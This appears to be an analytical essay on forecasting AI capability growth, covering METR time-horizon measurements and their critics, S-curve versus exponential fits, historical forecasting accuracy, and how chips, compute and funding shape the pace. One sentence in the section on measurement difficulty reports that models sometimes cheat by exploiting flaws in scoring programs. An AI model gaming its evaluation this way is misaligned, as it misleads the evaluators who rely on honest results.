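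The objection matters less for the trend, because METR finds very similar doubling times at 50% and 80% success. If the shape of the success curve stays the same, demanding more reliability lowers every model's time horizon by the same factor, which delays each milestone without changing the pace. Moving from 50% to 80% cuts the time horizon by a factor of four. Making that up takes two doublings, or seven to nine months at recent rates.

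A model with a 50% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those.

On the second point, METR agrees with Marcus that the figure applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

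In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but raised a more basic objection, that how long a task takes people is a flawed measure of its difficulty. Experts took nearly 24 hours on one task, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, but a task can be long without being hard. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis partly answers this objection. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time people take predicts difficulty for AI fairly well, except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

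That result can't show whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they don't, and that METR timed too few people from too narrow a circle. Witkin relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model never deals with other agents and rarely has to ration resources, and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

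Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far if it means that progress on the benchmark is unrelated to progress at work, because a model that gets better at debugging in METR's tests will probably also be better at debugging for an employer. But the size of the gap between benchmark and workplace performance matters, and so does whether it is growing.

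### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about AI agents in their own research. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

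METR's November measurement gives a similar gap. If 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%, the 7-hour figure is still around 25 times the figure for OpenAI.

Some of this gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take METR's professionals more than two hours. The remaining gap is a factor of about three, which vague instructions and unhelpful tools could plausibly explain.

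A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by only about a year and a half at the November pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates that make it possible to check this roughly. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the two rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives these time horizons:

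| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 80% success, Naam is right that growth was slow. At 50%, the time horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend. The two rates differ because agents improved more on longer tasks, so success now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend a curve from tasks that take hours down to tasks that take minutes. Still, the calculation suggests that agents at OpenAI are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. METR's tasks have not shown this difference.

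Success at OpenAI also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers assign. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand to an agent and probably try harder things as agents improve. The average success rate could then stay flat while the agents got much better. It could also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers learn which jobs agents fail at and stop assigning them. Until OpenAI reports success on a fixed set of tasks over time, Naam's figures are better evidence of how useful agents are now than of how fast they are improving.

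### Why it is getting harder to measure

METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly saturated Time Horizon 1.1, a month after its release, and that METR needed longer tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to test on people. Having four people attempt each of a hundred 27-hour tasks would take 10,800 hours of work, or more than five years for one person working full-time, even if every attempt succeeded. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks four times as long as the best model's time horizon would last about seven months.

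Models sometimes cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring program, so METR also has reviewers check suspicious attempts by hand. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models.

Comparing models with people is also becoming less informative. In November, METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model does a task better than the person whose time is used as the baseline, that time no longer shows how much more the model could improve.

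The remaining weaknesses are in work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at, say, choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

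The time horizon measures the kind of work on which AI has improved fastest, so its trend probably overstates how fast AI is improving at everything else. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, but there are still too few tests of such tasks to estimate a doubling time.

### Steady, bending or speeding up?

The public record since 2024 fits a steady exponential better than a slowdown. Time horizons rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 4.2 months on average, very close to the 131 days that METR had estimated in January. S-curves can also be fitted to the same data, but it shows no downward bend so far.

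The case for a further acceleration in 2026 is weaker. METR's doubling time fell from 131 days in January to about 110 in November, a drop of 16%. Replacing the old tasks with Time Horizon 1.1 had already lowered it by 21%, so the new tasks could account for the whole change. Fable 5.2's score on Epoch's index is better evidence, because a model from another lab soon matched it. But its five-point lead over the previous record equals about four months of progress at the usual rate, and records always rise in steps. If the next few models also score well above the earlier trend, the case for a faster pace will be much stronger.

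Short lulls in progress are harder to rule out than long ones. If progress stopped for four months, the time horizon would be at about half the level the trend predicts, and METR's estimates for individual models can easily be wrong by that much. If it stopped for a year, the time horizon would be seven to ten times below the trend, which would be visible even in noisy data. Nothing like that has happened since 2023, so if AI has entered a hard middle, it has not yet caused a long plateau.

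## Can anyone tell in advance when progress will slow or speed up?

AI progress hasn't stopped for long since 2023, but people planning around it would like advance warning of the next slowdown. Forecasters have tried to predict changes in pace by fitting curves, using rules of thumb about how long trends last, and asking experts. The best-documented attempts either predicted a slowdown that didn't happen or failed to predict a speed-up.

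### A slowdown dated to June 2025

The logistic curve that put the inflection point at 6 June 2025 looked like a very good fit. Ge and colleagues fitted it to the time horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between curve and data) was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Since the time horizons are in minutes, the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

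Much of this advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured the misses. They chose the curve with the smallest squared misses in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, where only the proportional miss matters. Suppose a curve is 20% off for both GPT-4, with a time horizon of 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with one of 137 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the two misses count equally. In minutes they are 0.8 and 27, and after squaring, GPT-5's miss counts more than a thousand times as much as GPT-4's. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the models of the last year or so, whose time horizons had risen along a fairly straight line. Both the middle of an S-curve and a short, noisy piece of an exponential look like that.

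Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the curves were built to minimise different errors. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, which they say was unavoidable with so few models.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so their inflection date of early June 2025 also implies a limit on AI's time horizon. METR estimated time horizons of around 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The curve must therefore have been near two hours in early June, which makes the ceiling about four hours. Even doubling GPT-5's time horizon gives only 4.6 hours.

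| Measurement | Published by METR | 50% time horizon | Multiple of a four-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours | 4 |
| Best public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 7 |

The first row was already public when Ge and colleagues wrote. METR's update log shows that Opus 4.5 was added on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on their preprint, and GPT-5.2 on 4 February, five days before. Neither is among the 15 models. Opus 4.5 didn't refute the ceiling by itself, since its confidence interval ran from just under 2 hours to over 20, according to the AI news site Aigazine. But the fit gives the newest models most of the weight, so including Opus 4.5's estimate of nearly five hours would have raised the ceiling and delayed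 the inflection point. Opus 4.6 followed two weeks later, and its whole interval, from 5 to 66 hours, was above the implied ceiling. The switch to a new task suite in January can't explain the gap, because METR found that the new estimates for older models mostly fell within the old intervals.

Their second model, which multiplies one S-curve for the base model by another for reasoning, put the two inflection points at 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

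This model lasted longer but has probably failed too. Both of its curves were past their inflection points after June 2026, so their product could at most quadruple from then on. METR's original seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about five hours for that summer, which would put the ceiling below 20 hours. It would probably be nearer ten, because the base model's curve had been flattening for 18 months. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours in November, well above either figure, although they used different tasks.

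METR's original trend was no more accurate. A time horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about three hours by February 2026, a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.6. This exponential forecast was fragile, as Ge and colleagues had argued, but it was too low rather than too high.

The version of their paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, replaces the earlier title, a question, with the firmer *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still says that the inflection point has passed and that the data don't support exponential growth even over short periods. It also sensibly calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and the June 2025 date would be a useful test case.

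### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data because, with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Estimating the ceiling requires measuring how much proportional growth has slowed, and early on it has barely slowed.

The next table shows the effect of a 10% error in measuring the current growth rate. It assumes that the forecaster knows the initial growth rate exactly and that progress is logistic, so actual forecasts would be worse.

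| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | True ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Estimated ceiling with a 10% error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 50 | from 8.5 to no ceiling at all |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 5.3 to 100 |
| 25% | 75% | 4 | 3.1 to 5.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The estimate becomes useful at about the inflection point, when the fastest growth is over. Epidemic researchers have found the same in practice. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015–16 Zika outbreak in Brazil, estimates of the final number of cases settled only once the data ran slightly past the inflection point.

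Recognising a turning point can also take time. Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak came in two waves, and *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* calculates that a curve-fitting method would have taken ten days to detect the first wave's slowdown, five to detect the start of the second wave, and seven to detect its slowdown. A forecaster who fitted a single S-curve to the first wave would have predicted a ceiling just before cases rose again. Forecasters of AI progress could make the same mistake if a new method arrived just as an old one levelled off.

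Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) showed in *Predictability* that even a visible bend in a growth curve can mislead. They fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into lockdown, when the curve was already bending. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the outbreak to a peak, and a 74% chance that growth would slow for a while and then continue exponentially at a lower rate. The two outcomes look alike at first. Cases actually peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the model may have been right about the earlier measures.

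Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise using simulated cases with no errors or gaps, and the possible futures still diverged quickly. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow them. Chance matters as well. In *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, the final size of a simulated outbreak usually varied by more than its average, even when the forecaster knew every parameter of the model.

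Some turning points have been predictable. The study *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. The forecast gave only three days' notice, and people are more likely to hear about forecasts that came true. The Zika researchers suggest forecasting further ahead by using knowledge from outside the case counts. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the outbreak would probably turn before then.

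An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and epidemiologists can roughly count them. To predict an AI slowdown the same way, forecasters would need to know what progress will run out of. They can count chips and dollars, but nobody knows how many good research ideas are left or how much capability a given amount of computing will eventually produce.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

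*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks some famous cases in which people predicted too early that a trend would slow. Besides the solar projections and the curve from Ge and colleagues, it includes the United Nations' repeated forecasts that falling birth rates would decline more slowly. They kept falling at the same pace. South Korea's birth rate may now have levelled off, but those of Colombia and Chile are still falling.

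This list can't establish that people more often predict a slowdown too early than too late, because it leaves out those who expected a trend to continue after it had begun to slow. In the 1960s, for instance, many planners expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel.

The essay recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend that has lasted t years ends within the next s years with probability s/(t + s). The essay dates rapid AI progress from 2019, so it gives this seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. The law assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if at least seven-ninths of its life has already passed, and the chance of that is two in nine.

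The answer depends on when the trend began. If it began in 2012, when deep learning took off, the trend is 14 years old and the chance falls to 12.5%. If it began in early 2024, when progress sped up, the chance is over 40%. All three dates are defensible, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

The chance that a trend ends soon also depends on whether "on average" means the median or the mean in the statement that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The 22% chance of an end within two years comes from a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few very large values, with a *median* remaining life of seven years. If seven years is instead the *mean*, the median is only about three years and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. According to the essay, it is also unclear what assuming a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

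A more serious problem is that, under Lindy's law, a trend becomes less likely to end soon as it gets older. A seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next year, and a fourteen-year-old one has a 7% chance. That seems reasonable for a geyser, the essay's example, if the only information is when it last erupted. It's wrong for an epidemic, which uses up susceptible people as it spreads and is closer to its end after twenty days of doubling than after ten. AI progress has relied on rapidly growing budgets, so in this respect it may be more like the epidemic.

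The rule only estimates when a trend will change, not whether progress will slow down or speed up. At the last clear change, in 2024, progress sped up.

The essay uses Lindy's law to argue that people who say AI will never reach some frightening level should either explain what will stop it or accept the default. That is fair, but the same default applies to their opponents. If a forecast needs the current trend to last ten more years, the rule implies a 59% chance that the trend will end first.

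### Technology as a random walk

A better-tested default comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if solar panels get unexpectedly cheap one year, the forecast for later years starts from the new price and doesn't return to the old trend.

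To forecast τ years ahead, they take today's level and add τ times the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error, in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and more past data doesn't remove it. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope. It grows faster with the forecast's distance ahead but shrinks with a longer record. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of a typical yearly shock.

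| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes to learn from | With 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from various past dates, using only earlier data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew over longer forecasts much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as the table implies because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. A model adjusted for this carryover matched the errors well at nearly every forecast length.

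The records include sudden changes of trend, which the model doesn't predict. Farmer and Lafond found that these breaks were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, they gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Such a forecast allows for a slowdown but doesn't predict when one will happen.

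They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Among the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of the average yearly improvement, plus a small constant. A fast technology covers more ground in a year, but its shocks are larger in about the same proportion, so the date of a milestone is about as uncertain, in years, as it is for a slow technology. With seven years of data, the predicted date of a milestone expected in three years would typically be off by nearly two years in either direction.

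AI may not fit this pattern. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved about 2.3-fold a year, while METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year. The time horizon's trend has also been steadier than the three-quarters ratio implies. The sample is also biased towards technologies that kept improving, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement. Even so, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. The formula is probably most useful as a warning about long-range dates, because with seven years of data, even much smaller yearly shocks add up over a decade.

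### How the forecasters did

Professional forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

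| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

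Todd expected more progress than most people did on both FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The largest forecasting error was about unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve one on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

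Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow, and both could have been avoided. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell about midway between the old trend and the new one. A forecast from Farmer and Lafond's model would not have assumed any return to the old trend line, though with several years of data it would also have given the recent speed-up limited weight. Todd also misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of success, so it's comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks like a gain of only two points.

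The record looks better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines survey forecasts of AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other tests, of computer use and programming, were fairly close, and the median for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Farmer and Lafond would predict smaller errors over a shorter period, although the two exercises also asked different people.

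Todd's results don't prove that AI forecasters are generally too cautious, because most of the misses share a cause, the faster trend after 2024. They are closer to one repeated mistake than to many separate ones. If progress had fallen back to the old pace, the same cautious forecasts would have looked right. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

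### Moving the date of general AI

Expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, have swung much more than measured progress has. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes these swings. At the start of 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, Sam Altman announced that the company knew how to build AGI, and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in July 2031. A year later they expected it in November 2033, so the expected wait had grown from six and a half years to nearly eight.

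The reasons for this delay were sensible. Many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier jobs, such as organising an event, but mostly it didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips in the world to increase it from a minute to a hundred minutes for ordinary use. Reinforcement learning also seemed to need an enormous amount of computing relative to what models learned from it. Each argument implied that the gains of 2024 and 2025 were a one-off.

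Progress continued anyway, partly because costs fell. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles. A year later it matched the result for $11 a question. The argument that developers can't afford another hundredfold increase is much weaker if the same work becomes 400 times cheaper. The estimate of reinforcement learning's inefficiency also relied on limited data from early models. 80,000 Hours had already expressed doubts about the pessimistic case in January 2026, because companies had so far found something new to scale up whenever the returns to an old method shrank.

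By February 2026, expected dates were getting earlier again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and programmers were finding that AI agents could do work that they had until recently had to do themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests the models may have crossed a threshold of usefulness while the underlying pace of progress stayed the same.

With seven years of data, Farmer and Lafond's ratio gives a typical error of more than three years for a milestone six or seven years away. Metaculus's shift of a little over two years is smaller than that, so the swings are not large given how uncertain any such date should be. They seem dramatic mainly because people quote a single date.

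The speed-up at Anthropic shows how little warning these dates can give. METR estimated the new pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that the result surprised METR's staff. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When the faster pace began in October 2025, AI experts were relatively calm and the expected date of AGI was moving later.

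## How do money, chips and release decisions change the pace?

Even if researchers had good ideas at a steady rate, AI would improve unevenly. Developers need chips to test ideas and train models, and money to pay for the chips. They also choose when outsiders see the results. Chips and money affect how fast AI actually improves, while release decisions mostly affect how fast it appears to improve.

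### New chips arrive in waves

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) suggest in *The Epoch Brief* that it may reflect a lull between chip generations.

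Nvidia's accounts fit that explanation. The company had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July. In the quarter to 25 October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Data-centre revenue rose by about $19 billion, or 21%, over the previous quarter, so it would have been flat without Rubin.

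Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* counted all the AI chips sold so far and found that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agent in the middle of a long task holds a lot of text in memory and adds a little at each step, so a chip's memory and the speed at which it moves data matter as well as its arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell generation is much better at this, and by Epoch's index one of its GB300 chips can serve as many agents as eight of the older H200s.

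The switch to Blackwell is a one-off gain, though. Epoch expects the next switch, to Rubin, to bring only a 2.2-fold improvement per chip, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The index also measures potential rather than actual performance. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the speed the index implied.

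Computing capacity grows in bigger steps for a single developer than for the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the record stayed at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips from September 2024 until February 2025, when it jumped to 200,000. Even a lab with good ideas has to wait for construction if its next training run needs a site that large.

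The leading labs' computing power has also grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a lab starts with 10% of the world's AI computing power and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 26% after two years and would need all of it after five. Labs can't keep growing faster than the total indefinitely, even if chip factories keep expanding at the same rate.

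### The one-off boost from reinforcement learning

The computing used for a new training method can grow much faster than the supply of chips for a while, if the method starts with a tiny share of them. Reinforcement learning for reasoning used very little computing when it took off. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on this stage of training R1, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, while labs often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. In 2025, The Decoder estimated that reasoning training typically took 10^23 to 10^24 operations, compared with more than 10^26 for the largest training runs.

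Developers were then increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI pointed out that at this rate it would match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. The next table shows a made-up case in which reinforcement learning starts at 0.1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every four months until it makes up half.

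| Months | All training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth over the previous four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10 | 0.6% | 10-fold |
| 8 | 2,500 | 100 | 4% | 10-fold |
| 12 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 10-fold |
| 16 | 6,300 | 3,200 | 50% | 3.2-fold |
| 20 | 10,100 | 5,000 | 50% | 1.6-fold |

Suppose that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount of capability. The first year brings three such increases, the second about 0.9, and each later year 0.6, so the yearly gain from reinforcement learning falls by four-fifths. The model keeps its earlier gains, so it stays ahead of the old trend but stops pulling further ahead. This slowdown happens even though total training compute grows fourfold every year and nobody has run out of ideas.

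By The Decoder's figures, reinforcement learning had a 100-fold to 1,000-fold gap to close. At tenfold every four months, closing it would take 10 to 15 months, so the boost should have ended by about autumn 2026. This reasoning was the basis for an early 2026 forecast that progress would slow that year and return to its old pace in 2027.

So far the forecast looks wrong, because neither the November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues nor Epoch's index shows a slowdown. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning grew more slowly than expected and still has room to grow. Labs don't publish its share of their training compute, so outsiders can't check. The new Blackwell chips may also have helped. They do best at agent work, which is similar to reinforcement learning, where a model attempts practice tasks over and over. Capacity for reinforcement learning may therefore have grown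 faster than raw computing power. Or something else may have kept up the pace as the boost from reinforcement learning faded, such as better pretraining, which sped up at OpenAI after February 2026, or AI's contribution to research.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Claude Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR later said it was confident that Anthropic's faster progress over the whole year did not come from faster growth in training compute, The Indian Express reported. A one-off compute boost is therefore a poor explanation for the year's faster progress, though it could still explain part of that model's jump.

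### What if computing power grew more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown in computing would delay AI. They combine the Jones model of research with the assumption that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Research effort in their version consists only of computing power for experiments. In the long run, this gives:

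growth rate of time horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth rate of computing power

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. In the bracket, the 1 is the contribution of bigger training runs, and r, the returns to research, is the contribution of better algorithms that come from more experiments. If ε and r are constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

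The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and uses about 0.95 for r, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. If computing power grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would then grow 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold growth METR first measured.

To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same algorithms for every size. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over a range of about 10,000-fold, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

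They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown would delay a model that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 on the old trend comes a year late, and one due in 2035 comes seven years late. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed ε to fall as computing power grows, the delay to one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

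The proportional rule changes little when the model includes human researchers. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI researchers can't keep improving algorithms without more chips. If they can, the delays would be much shorter.

Recent progress has also been faster than the formula predicts. With a multiplier of 0.9, tenfold yearly growth in the time horizon would require computing power to grow about 13-fold a year, and no lab has sustained that rate for long. At METR's latest doubling time, one-month tasks would arrive in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The formula doesn't account for the boost from a method growing from a tiny share of training compute to a large one, so it may become more accurate once that boost ends. For now, it is better for estimating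 how much slower growth in computing power would delay progress than for predicting when any milestone will arrive.

### AI winters

Funding for AI has fallen sharply before. In the mid-1970s, governments cut their support for AI research after critical reviews such as Britain's Lighthill report. In the late 1980s, companies lost faith in expert systems (programs that followed hand-written rules), and the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. Historians call these periods AI winters and often date them to 1974–80 and 1987–2000, although the second has no clear end.

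Sceptics cite the AI winters as proof that AI can stall for years between one S-curve and the next. Others reply that the winters were slumps in funding and reputation, and are hard to find in measurements of AI's abilities. Their main example is computer chess during the second winter, when the program Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988 and its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

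The chess record shows that progress can continue after funding collapses, but it covers only one task. Chess programs improved largely because computers got faster, and people bought those computers for offices and homes, whatever they thought of AI. Today, however, the money for AI chips comes mainly from spending on AI. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter to October. If investors gave up on AI now, computing power would grow more slowly too, so a new AI winter would probably slow measured progress more than the earlier ones did.

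### How long can spending keep growing?

Investors could lose patience if each improvement costs far more than the last. In a code-generation example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A $1 billion budget would raise it to only about 80%, and a $1 trillion budget to 90%. CSET saw early signs that such diminishing returns were slowing the growth of the largest models. That warning was premature, partly because researchers found cheaper ways to improve results, which CSET had also noted.

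Even willing investors can't sustain today's growth in computing spending for long. Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the US economy produces. Threefold growth from the same starting point would take it to $3.2 trillion.

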